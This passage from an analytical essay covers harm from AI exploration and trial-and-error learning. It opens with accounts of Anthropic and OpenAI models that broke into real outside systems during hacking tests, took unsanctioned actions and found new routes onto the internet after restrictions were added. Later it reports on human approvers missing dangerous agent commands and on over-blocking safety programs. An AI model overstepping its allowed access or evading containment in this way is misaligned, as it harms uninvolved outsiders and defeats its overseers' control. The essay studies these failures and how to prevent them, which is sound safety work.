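One harmful run in 23,500 is a rate of about 0.004%, and someone who supervised a few hundred runs would probably never see one. If every run carries the same independent risk, then

Chance of at least one harmful run in N = 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^N

This gives about a 4% chance of at least one harmful run in 1,000 runs, 63% in 23,500 and 99% in 100,000. If nobody fixed anything, we would expect about 43 harmful runs in a million.

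The runs were not really independent, because four of the six came from the same test and hit the same company. Counting incidents instead gives three in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. At that rate, 100,000 runs still have an 88% chance of producing at least one incident. An operator working at this scale should therefore expect to cause an attack of this kind, even though any individual company has little reason to expect one.

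The rate also depends heavily on which runs are counted. The 141,006 were runs in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could have obtained internet access, and the rate may be much higher among runs that had it. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a related test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and found no evidence of harm to anyone.

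The January incident was outside the 141,006, so it doesn't belong in the same count as the six. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven harmful runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, which sounds far more reassuring than one in 23,500 even though it covers the same break-ins plus one more.

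The rate of harm per run also doesn't measure how many people one run can affect. Anthropic's seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, enough for thousands of trials. One run reached 15 outside systems through a single package. At Hugging Face, most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, but the few that worked were enough to cause harm. An approver should therefore multiply the expected number of harmful runs by the number of outsiders each could reach, and demand a much lower rate when many parties are exposed.

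### A faulty set-up or faulty conduct

In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The company had told the models to attack and said they were offline, but had left them connected. Meta similarly blamed its tester. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, takes a similar view of such incidents in general: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the harm possible.

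OpenAI put more emphasis on its models' behaviour. The models had no direct internet access, and the company said they went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". The set-up still mattered, since OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and its barriers had flaws. But OpenAI had already tried to fix it. After agents compromised part of its internal research systems, the company added restrictions on 5 and 6 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents found another way onto the internet the next day. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that similar behaviour in several developers' models suggests the problem is hard to solve, since the developers could make so much money by solving it.

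In September, Anthropic moved towards this second reading, saying it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on what they had written. Its researchers re-ran the models from points partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they received. The model that had published the harmful package behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had attacked the company with the shared name responded to hints that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model had originally stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real, which the July report had treated as encouraging. It carried on in most of the re-runs.

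Anthropic also built a simulated version of a badly configured test. The model from the package incident took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their rate may not predict what they would do to a real company. Even so, 30% is high for models that are supposed to behave better.

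Anthropic still believes that none of its four break-ins would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. This is compatible with its September findings, because the break-ins required both an open connection and a model that would use it against strangers. OpenAI's case is harder to explain by the test set-up alone, because nobody had left the connection open.

If the set-up was at fault, the operator can check every connection, state which systems the model may touch, and test the same model again. It should also give the model a way to abort its task, because in the January incident the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to do so. If the model's conduct was at fault, repairing the barrier is not enough, because the same model may find another gap. The operator then has to change the model or stop using it, test any replacement in a simulation first, and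 plan for everyone it could reach if the barrier failed.

Both companies acted on both readings. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic later paused some training too. OpenAI tightened its network controls and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

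When an operator lists the people a trial could harm, it is safer to assume that the model's conduct was at fault for a break-in. An operator that wrongly blames the model loses some time and perhaps a useful model. If it wrongly blames the set-up, the next break-in will affect another outsider, who will have to deal with it first even if someone else is legally liable.

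## Measuring the cost of exploration and dividing it

Once an operator knows whom its trials could affect, it needs to estimate the cost of exploration and how that cost will be divided among those people. How to judge whether the division is fair was still an open question in March 2018, when about fifty experts met in Philadelphia to discuss fairness in machine learning. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) reports that the experts wanted to know when one group bears too much of the cost, and whether refusing to explore also causes unfairness.

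### Splitting regret by group

To find out who bears the regret in a bandit problem, add it up separately for each group:

Regret of a group = sum over all options of (gap × number of times the group received the option)

A group's regret is the difference in value between the best option open to that group and the options its members received, summed over its members. The group figures add up to the total regret, so to calculate them the operator needs only existing theory and a record of who belongs to which group.

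The number of trials depends on how hard it is to tell two options apart. Suppose results scatter around each option's true value in a bell curve with a variance of one. After n trials, the chance that a worse option's average overshoots by the whole gap is roughly e^(−n × gap² / 2). A system that will make T choices wants this chance to be no more than about 1/T, which gives:

Trials needed = 2 ln T / gap²

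Regret = trials × gap = 2 ln T / gap

Ruling out an option adds the most regret when it is nearly as good as the best one. Halving the gap between the two quadruples the trials needed and halves the loss from each, so the regret doubles. The number of choices made matters much less, and increasing it from 10,000 to a million raises the regret by only half.

The upper confidence bound algorithm is a common way to decide when to run these trials. It gives each option an optimistic score, its average result so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and picks the option with the highest score. An option's margin shrinks each time the system tries it.

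### How one group's data can hurt another

Raghavan and colleagues found that data from other people can make a group worse off. In their example, a navigation service must choose between two bridges without knowing which is faster. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one. One minority driver in twenty can reach both, so the service has a choice only for these drivers.

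When the bridges look about equally good, an optimistic algorithm picks the one it has less data on. With the majority present, it has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it sends the drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. If it served the minority alone, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send those drivers over the top one. The majority's presence therefore delays them if the top bridge is faster and saves them time if the bottom bridge is faster.

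No algorithm can get the better result in both cases. Raghavan and colleagues set the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, which is too small to detect reliably with T users. In at least one case, the minority's regret therefore grows in proportion to √T, while the optimistic algorithm, run on the right population for that case, would have kept it below a fixed amount.

The total loss is small in absolute terms. With a million users, the bridges differ by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 and about 2,500 drivers have a choice, so together they lose at most 2.5. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because the difference between the bridges shrinks as the planned number of users grows. They show that if the difference stays fixed and the service runs long enough, the majority's presence can only help. A service with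 a limited life may not run long enough for this to hold, but an approver probably has more reason to worry about one group doing another's exploring than about this loss.

### When nobody has to explore deliberately

Sometimes the operator can avoid the question of who should explore by using a greedy algorithm, which always gives each person the option that currently looks best for them. The usual objection is that it can get stuck. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, describe one that starts by trying each option once. If the best option happens to fail and another succeeds, the algorithm never tries the best one again.

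Differences between people can prevent this. Suppose a clinic's records wrongly favour one drug. If patients vary enough in age, weight and medical history, the other drug will still look best for some of them, and treating those patients with it will correct the mistake. Raghavan and colleagues prove that a greedy algorithm then does almost as well as any other. Their proof assumes that the expected result is a weighted sum of known features, that every feature has some random variation, and that the algorithm takes in new data in batches. Under these conditions, the harm in the bridge example essentially disappears too. A follow-up, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020), allows the random variation to be correlated across options.

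Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove a similar result for two options, provided that each option looks best for a varied set of people whatever the current estimates are. An operator may not know whether this holds, so they also propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts without exploring, keeps testing whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and begins to explore only if they are not.

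*A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) provides most of the evidence on how often greedy algorithms work in practice. It tested algorithms on more than 500 existing datasets, revealing only the result of the option each algorithm chose. An exploring algorithm did best overall, and the greedy one was "a surprisingly close second", although it explored too little on some datasets. In a later version of their paper, Bastani and colleagues describe the result more favourably, saying that greedy beat a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of the 524 datasets. Neither description gives a success rate for live services, because the test left out changes over time, such as shifts in readers' tastes.

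The theory is less encouraging, because Slivkins and colleagues show that a greedy algorithm is sure to succeed only if learning a worse option's true value is enough to prove that it is worse. Two options whose values add up to a known number meet this condition, but most standard problems don't when the system knows nothing about the individual. When the system does know something, the algorithm may succeed or fail, and success seems to require both varied people and a fairly simple formula linking their features to results. If a problem doesn't meet the condition, the algorithm has some chance of getting permanently stuck on a worse option, though this chance may be very small.

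Skipping exploration also has a drawback later on. Bietti and colleagues warn that a greedy system's logs are a poor basis for judging the options it passed over.

### The cheapest explorers

When exploration is necessary, a system that minimises total regret assigns it to whoever loses least from each trial. Suppose a service will make 10,000 choices, half for group A and half for group B. Both groups can receive a shared option worth 0.5. A's best option is worth 0.6, B's is worth 0.9, and neither group can use the other's. The service already knows the two best values and has to learn only about the shared option. If each group learned alone, the costs would be:

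Group A: 2 ln 10,000 / 0.1² ≈ 1,842 trials, at a loss of 1,842 × 0.1 ≈ 184

Group B: 2 ln 10,000 / 0.4² ≈ 115 trials, at a loss of 115 × 0.4 ≈ 46

If the groups pool their data, B can use the results of A's 1,842 trials and needs none of its own. A still loses 184, B loses nothing, and the total drops from 230 to 184. If B instead does the 115 trials it needs, A has 1,727 left to do. A then loses 173, B loses 46, and the total is 219. Each trial that moves from A to B reduces A's loss by 0.1 and increases B's by 0.4, so a service that minimizes only the total loss will leave all the trials with A.

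Baek and Farias prove that this pattern is general. If one group's best option is worth less than every other group's, a policy with the lowest possible total regret leaves that group with no benefit from pooling. The group is "worst-off" only in the sense that its best option is the least valuable, and its members need not be poor or ill. Group A loses no more than it would have lost alone. The complaint is that A does all the exploring and B gets the whole benefit.

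Nobody has to program the system to do this. While no one tries the shared option, its optimistic score slowly rises. Once the score passes 0.6, the service gives the option to someone in A, and the score falls again. It rarely reaches 0.9, so B rarely gets the option. The conflict disappears if the shared option is A's best, because A will then use it anyway and B can learn from A's results without anyone giving up a better option.

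The example follows the simplest case in the paper, with different numbers, and shares its assumption that the option is worth the same to both groups. That assumption can be dangerous in medicine. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* that women have notably more adverse drug reactions than men, but few trials examine sex differences. If B's members react differently from A's, A's trials do not establish what works for B, and B may end up with the wrong treatment if it never explores.

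### The Nash solution and its price

To find a fairer division, Baek and Farias turn to the theory of bargaining. They start from what each group would lose alone and count how much it gains by pooling. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that only one way of choosing a division meets four conditions:

- No other division would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.
- Groups in identical positions gain equally.
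- The units in which a group measures its gains make no difference.
- Taking away a division that nobody chose does not change the choice.

The division that meets all four is the one with the largest product of gains. If B does x of the 1,842 trials in the example, then:

A's gain = 0.1x

B's gain = 46 − 0.4x

The product is largest when x is about 58. A then loses 178 and B loses 23, for a total of 201. A gains 6 out of a possible 12 and B gains 23 out of a possible 46, so each group gets half of its maximum gain. A's loss falls by only 3%, but every unit that A saves adds four to B's loss.

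Baek and Farias define the price of fairness as the share of the possible saving that the fairer division gives up. Pooling could save 46.05 in total, and the Nash solution saves 28.78:

Price of fairness = (46.05 − 28.78) / 46.05 = 37.5%

Total regret rises by only 9%, so this is less bad than it sounds. For G groups, Baek and Farias prove that the price is at most 1 − r(2√G − 1)/G, where r is the smallest of the groups' maximum possible gains divided by the largest. A simpler limit of one half applies when every option is open either to all groups or to just one, as in the example. In 500 randomly generated problems with three groups, the median price was 7%, and with fifty groups it was 1.5%. In problems they deliberately made lopsided, it rose from 33% to 52%.

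All these figures come from formulas for the very long run. Baek and Farias simulated a case with option values of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 over 3,000 choices and averaged the results of 500 runs. Under the algorithm that minimises total regret, B's regret almost stopped growing after about 200 choices, as the theory predicts. The Nash version raised total regret by 4.7%, whereas the long-run formulas give about 10%. So the amounts in the worked example are rough, but the direction of the effect seems reliable.

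### Warfarin doses

Baek and Farias tested the idea on warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients. They used records of 5,700 patients in nine countries whose doctors had already found the right dose by trial and error, so nobody took part in a new experiment. They fitted a model that uses weight, genes and other facts about a patient to predict whether a low, medium or high dose is right. They then assumed the model was correct and calculated the regret each group would bear while an algorithm learned the doses. The figures are multiples of ln T. The study's racial groups A, B and C are unrelated to the groups in the worked example.

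| Patients | Each group alone | Least total regret | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| All ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

Pooling data across races more than halves total regret, but under the policy with the lowest total regret, race C gets only 7.6 of the 100.4 saved. The Nash solution more than triples C's saving to 24.6 and reduces the total saving by just 0.8%. Race B takes on most of the burden removed from C. When patients are grouped by age instead, the Nash solution reduces the total saving by about 6%, and people aged 70 and over take on the extra burden. A doctor might reasonably reject that result if a wrong dose is more dangerous for older patients. The model does not account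 for this difference in danger because it scores every wrong dose the same.

### Choosing a rule

The Nash solution is only one way to divide the cost. Applied to groups A and B, the main alternatives give very different results (totals may be out by one because of rounding):

| Rule | A loses | B loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 184 | 46 | 230 |
| Least total | 184 | 0 | 184 |
| Nash solution | 178 | 23 | 201 |
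| Equal gains from pooling | 175 | 37 | 212 |
| Equal numbers of trials | 92 | 368 | 461 |
| Smallest possible loss for whichever group loses most | 147 | 147 | 295 |
| Best results for the group with the worse options | 0 | 737 | 737 |
| B does the trials it needs | 173 | 46 | 219 |
| A explores and B pays it half of what B saves | 161 | 23 | 184 |

Dividing exploration equally can mean giving each group the same number of trials or the same gain from cooperating. If each group does 921 trials, B loses eight times as much as it would alone and has a strong reason to leave. Equal gains avoid this because both groups do better than they would separately.

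Protecting the worst-off is just as ambiguous, because it can mean the group that loses most or the group with the worst final results. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) minimises the loss of whichever group loses most, with an algorithm that comes close to the best possible result within a limited number of choices. The rule works well when many groups can use the same options. If 100 groups share everything, spreading the exploration evenly can cut each group's worst-case regret to about a tenth. With only A and B, it makes each lose 147, three times what B would lose alone. Someone who cares about final results instead of losses would go further and have B do all the exploring, since B would still average about 0.75 per choice, against A's 0.6.

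The principle that those who benefit should pay also has two versions. In the first, B does the trials it needs, so A gains a little from pooling and B gains nothing. In the second, A does all the trials and B compensates it, so both groups gain and the total stays at its minimum. The second version is the best arrangement in the table for losses that money can make good, such as a late journey or a bad price. Money is a poor remedy for a failed treatment, and Chouldechova and Roth caution that payments may be distasteful in some settings. The payment is also settled in advance for an expected loss, unlike compensation after an injury.

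Where payment is unsuitable, the Nash solution has a good claim, because both groups do better than they would alone and the total stays fairly low. It does nothing, however, for unlucky individuals within a group, such as the first patients in a trial. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, judge a policy by the expected result m(t) of each person t, combined as follows:

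M(p) = [ (m(1)^p + m(2)^p + … + m(T)^p) / T ]^(1/p)

When p = 1, this is the ordinary average, so the best policy has the least total loss. As p approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, which is Nash's measure, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the person with the worst prospects counts. For two people with expected results of 0.9 and 0.1, the three values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

Sarkar and colleagues prove that strict fairness unavoidably increases the shortfall from the best possible result. With k options, T people and p = −q, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(k/T) when q is at most 1, but only to √(k^q/T) when q is larger. With ten options and q = 2, it takes roughly ten times as many people to reach the same shortfall as when q is at most 1, ignoring constants. Their algorithm keeps the shortfall close to this minimum by finding a reasonably good option early and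 pairing it with each riskier trial, so that nobody's expected result falls too low. Some people will still get the bad option, because the algorithm protects only their expected results. It also assumes that no option is harmful on average, so somebody must have screened the options first.

### People the formulas leave out

All these rules for dividing the cost count only subjects whom the system serves and whose results it records. Including costs to other people can change which plan is cheapest. Suppose each trial on group A also costs A's neighbours 0.35, for example in extra traffic, while trials on group B affect nobody else. The 1,842 trials on A would then cost A 184 and the neighbours 645, for a total of 829. The same trials on B would cost 737. The system would still choose A because it doesn't record the neighbours' losses.

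The Nash solution still fails if the neighbours are added as a third group. They were losing nothing before the trials began, so they can only lose from exploration, and Baek and Farias's measure gives a score of minus infinity to any policy that leaves a group without a gain. Every plan that affects the neighbours would therefore get the same score, whether they lost 1 or 1,000.

*Signed Exposure* (2026) partly addresses how to measure and divide the cost of exploration when a system's attention can harm the people who receive it. A learning system directs attention to some of these people because it is uncertain about them. The paper's method estimates the burden on each group and adjusts how much attention each receives until the burdens are equal, while reserving a shrinking share for random exploration. In the paper's tests, giving groups equal attention led to a burden ratio of 1.47.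 Equalising the burdens instead added almost nothing to the cost of learning.

This extends the accounts from people who wanted a service to people who are subjected to one. But *Signed Exposure* still relies on feedback the system can observe, and the system gets none from a pedestrian or from a company whose name happens to match a fictional target. The operator has to add those losses by hand. It can estimate what each kind of trial would cost the outsiders it has already listed, and add that amount to the cost of the trial before applying any rule for dividing it. If it cannot make even a rough estimate, it can cap the number of trials. Neither method is suitable when a trial could cause death or permanent injury, and the operator has to rule out those losses before it starts averaging.

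## Ruling out trials whose harm cannot be undone

Averaging losses and gains makes sense when later gains can offset the losses. A navigation service that delays a driver by ten minutes on Monday can save them ten minutes on Tuesday. But if an experimental route leads to a fatal crash, no number of quick journeys will make up for it. Most of the mathematics of learning systems is based on the assumption that every loss can be offset.

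### Why the usual guarantees need recoverable mistakes

The assumption takes several forms. Bandit theory usually limits how much one choice can lose, so a system with thousands of rounds left can make up for a bad start. Where one action affects the next, theorists often assume that somebody regularly resets the system, or that it can get from any situation to any other, a property called ergodicity. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, observe that in an ergodic world "there is no such thing as real danger".

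The assumption can also be implicit in how a system is scored. Some guarantees compare a system only with the best it could do from its present position. A robot at the bottom of a cliff then gets a perfect score, because nothing it could do there would help.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows what goes wrong without such an assumption. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, a system must choose between two untried actions, one of which leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, a wrong first choice produces a regret of 999 over 1,000 steps, and the regret keeps growing. A smarter system does no better, because it has no evidence about which action is better. It needs outside help, such as a person who knows the answer or an option already known to be safe.

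### An agent that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove a more surprising result about "strongly asymptotically optimal" agents. The expected future reward of such an agent approaches the best achievable from its current position, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer program could describe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) had already constructed one in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, so the result applies to at least one known agent.

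The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever, a condition called "No Heaven". Every event then either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with any fixed probability. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to press a certain button but presses it only three times.
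2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the fourth press, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program could describe it, so the guarantee covers it.
3. The agent never makes the fourth press, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it forever passes up the maximum and gets less, which breaks the guarantee.
4. The agent must therefore press a fourth time and, by the same argument, a fifth, and so on without end.
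5. If each press has at least a chance ε of causing some event, the chance that n presses have not caused it is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues compare incapacitation to a mental hospital taking away a patient's pens. The event could equally be a bystander's death. Strictly, the theorem covers only events that appear in the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards, but the agent would still keep trying the actions that cause an unrecorded death as long as it kept getting the opportunity.

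This does not mean that every learning system will eventually kill someone. Most practical systems, like the MSN software, lack that guarantee and have far fewer possible actions.

The theorem also does not specify how soon disaster would occur. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring, but it makes only about 14 exploratory trials in its first million steps. If each trial had a 1% chance of disaster, the agent would have about an 87% chance of avoiding disaster throughout those steps.

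An agent can also decide that it has explored enough. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives half a point, while another gives nothing until some unknown time and a full point afterwards. The agent initially assigns a 50% chance to that time never coming, so trying the second action at the start is worthwhile. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a point is only about 1%, and another attempt isn't worth losing half a point. This agent may never find the best action, but it doesn't have to try everything. An approver should be suspicious of anyone who promises that a system will both find the best action in any environment and never do something terrible on the way.

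### How small risks add up

Small risks add up over the steps of a single run just as they do over many hacking tests. If every step carries the same independent risk, a system that is 99.9% safe per step has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, since 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37. To raise that chance to 99%, each step must be about 99.999% safe.

Even 99.999% safety per trial is inadequate for a fast system. At 5,000 trials a day, such a system has a 78% chance of causing at least one disaster within 30 days. To have a 99% chance of avoiding disaster for a year, it would need a risk of about one in 180 million per trial, which is too low for a small pilot to confirm.

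When the steps carry different small risks, r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T, the chance of no disaster in T steps is roughly:

e^−(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

The approver therefore has to limit the sum of the risks. A system that keeps running trials at a fixed rate, each with the same risk, adds to this sum forever. Learning keeps the total down only if it makes later trials safer quickly enough.

### Asking a mentor

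Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, either a person or a system that people already trust. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and than three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. It handed over control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. Between explorations, however, Mentee takes whatever action looks best, and a misjudgement can still destroy it.

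Plaut and colleagues deal with this by making the agent ask in any unfamiliar situation, even if it thinks it knows the answer. Their objective is a product instead of a sum:

Chance of no catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Here μ_t is the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, if none has happened before. A single step with a value of 0.5 halves the product, even if the other 999 steps are perfect. The agent's regret is the average value of the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's, with both calculated for the situations the agent meets.

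At each step, a learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If the distance between that situation and the current one is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks for help and copies the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also occasionally asks for help at random so that the algorithm keeps learning.

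This relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor has shown what to do in one situation, doing the same in another situation at distance d from it adds at most L × d to the risk, where L is a fixed number. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

The agent can then do worse than the mentor only when the algorithm proposes a different action in a situation that looks familiar. Each such error adds at most Lε to the risk, so R errors add at most LεR. A smaller ε reduces the risk from each error but makes the agent ask more questions. Plaut and colleagues choose ε so that both the total added risk and the share of steps with a question approach zero as the planned run gets longer. They also prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even when some moves are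 irreversible.

The number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. With ten features, the agent would still be asking on one step in ten after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless surgeon may be about as dangerous as the surgeon.

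### Abstaining when nobody can help

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a system that has nobody to ask but can always abstain. In each round, the system receives a case and either abstains or acts on a policy it learned earlier. Abstaining scores zero, while acting scores at most one, with no lower limit.

They measure how unfamiliar a case is by its distance from a typical case where the policy helps. If extreme cases are common enough, a system that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. This is a serious problem for the many bandit algorithms that begin by trying every option once. But if every case is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee a good result, because acting may be disastrous and abstaining may miss a benefit every time.

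Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the typical case and divides it into small boxes. It always abstains outside the region. Inside, it acts and records the results, but it stops acting in a box once even an optimistic estimate of the score there is negative. If cases keep coming from the same source and similar cases give similar results, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

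The region's radius is ln T, where T is the number of rounds, or about 14 for a million rounds. If the score can drop by one point for each unit of distance, the algorithm will risk losing up to about 14 points in a single round to gain at most one. Over a long run, that risk is acceptable when the losses are money but not when they are lives. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable. To prevent deaths, the operator would have to draw the boundary so that even the worst result inside it is repairable, however long the run.

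| | Asking a mentor | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Requires | Someone competent who can answer in time | An option that is always safe |
| Learns from | The mentor's choices | The results of its own actions |
| In an unfamiliar case | Copies the mentor and learns | Does nothing and learns nothing |
| Main cost | The mentor's time | Missed benefits |
| Remaining danger | The mentor's mistakes, or a false resemblance | Losses inside the trusted region |

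A sensible system that can either ask a person or abstain would ask when someone is available and abstain when nobody is. A laboratory robot can often just stop, but a car that stops in fast traffic may cause a crash.

### What can go wrong with these remedies

Mentors get tired and may let dangerous actions through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, its programming agent. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but Hyrax reports that human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 89%. The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the comparison while arguing for automated review, but the decline over a session is what one would expect from repetitive work.

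Suppose an agent asks a mentor before taking each of 1,000 steps, and each step carries a 0.1% risk of disaster. A mentor who catches 13.6% of the dangerous steps raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 37% to only 42%, while one who catches 89% raises it to 90%. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans, so people may judge a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. Asking mentors what they would do, as both mentor algorithms do, probably also helps, because they can't answer by clicking "approve".

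Sometimes the mentor doesn't know which actions are safe either. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. If nobody understands the situation well enough to demonstrate a safe action, the system should abstain.

Similarity can mislead as well. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, the two X-ray spots would not be alike. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the situation would place them far apart, but writing that description requires knowing about the jump. In the Anthropic test where a fictional target shared its name with a real company, the most important difference was who owned the system. An operator can tell the software to treat any change of owner, or the arrival of a person, as unfamiliar, however similar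 everything else looks.

The two remedies differ most when a trial harms a third party and the system receives no record of it. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm learns from observed results, so it would keep acting in a box where the users gained and a bystander's loss went unrecorded. Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only from the mentor, so it can protect bystanders without observing the harm, provided the mentor thinks of them. Asking the mentor is therefore the better choice when harm may go unrecorded.

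Too much caution can cause harm. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a rule that a model should accept a worse expected outcome rather than risk irreversible harm, because missed opportunities usually recur. That is often true, but not for a patient who dies waiting for a treatment. When both acting and waiting can cause irreversible harm, a ban on risking such harm gives no way to choose between them, and the patient's own choice should carry great weight.

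In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a program that blocks an agent's action if the program cannot find an adequate way to undo it. In simulated airline, retail and telecoms tasks, the average score rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task. Stronger models often did worse with the program, and one model's retail score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These results suggest keeping the list of forbidden actions short, but they do not show that the blocking was a mistake, because the scores measured completed tasks and not prevented harm.

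### Sorting actions before the trial

To keep that list short, the operator can class actions before the system starts. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate actions with an exact undo from those that someone can only compensate for and those that nobody can repair. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve types of action by reversibility and consequence. Combining their examples gives three practical classes:

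| Class | Examples | What the system may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Creating a file, drafting a memo | Act and keep a record |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee, blocking a bank card | Act within a budget that a person has approved |
| Forbidden | Releasing a bank transfer, deleting the only copy of data, filing a report of suspicious activity | Nothing |

A person may still authorise a bank transfer. Nobody should authorise a trial that is likely to kill or permanently injure a bystander.

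Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out stricter tests for software agents. Their tests and the points above suggest this procedure:

1. List every action the system can take and its worst plausible effect on each party it could reach.
2. Class an action as reversible only if someone has saved the earlier state, the operator can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Try the undo procedure before relying on it.
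3. Otherwise, class it as compensable if a known remedy, at a cost the operator can cap, would leave the affected person in a position that person would accept.
4. Forbid everything else, including any action that nobody has classed.
5. Give a sequence the class of its worst step, as Kang and colleagues do, and check whether steps that are harmless alone become harmful together.
6. Check again just before acting, because a backup may have failed or a cancellation period may have ended.

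Testing the undo matters because undoing can itself cause harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved file after another person had edited it, they erased that person's work in all eight test cases. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definition, it is enough that whoever the agent acts for accepts the remaining difference. Step 3 departs from this because an operator might accept a loss that falls on somebody else.

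Classifying actions takes judgement. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible. An email's class should depend on its content, because a correction can fix a wrong meeting time but cannot make a stranger forget a patient's diagnosis. Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft ratings with AI assistance, agreed with only 75 and chose a stricter class for 67. Two people should therefore classify each action independently, and the operator should use the stricter answer until they resolve any difference.

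The EU AI Act has a similar but narrower test. Article 60 covers real-world trials of high-risk systems outside supervised test programmes. One of its conditions, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This works well for a loan refusal, which a bank can overturn the next day, but less well for a car's decision not to brake, which may be irreversible within a second.

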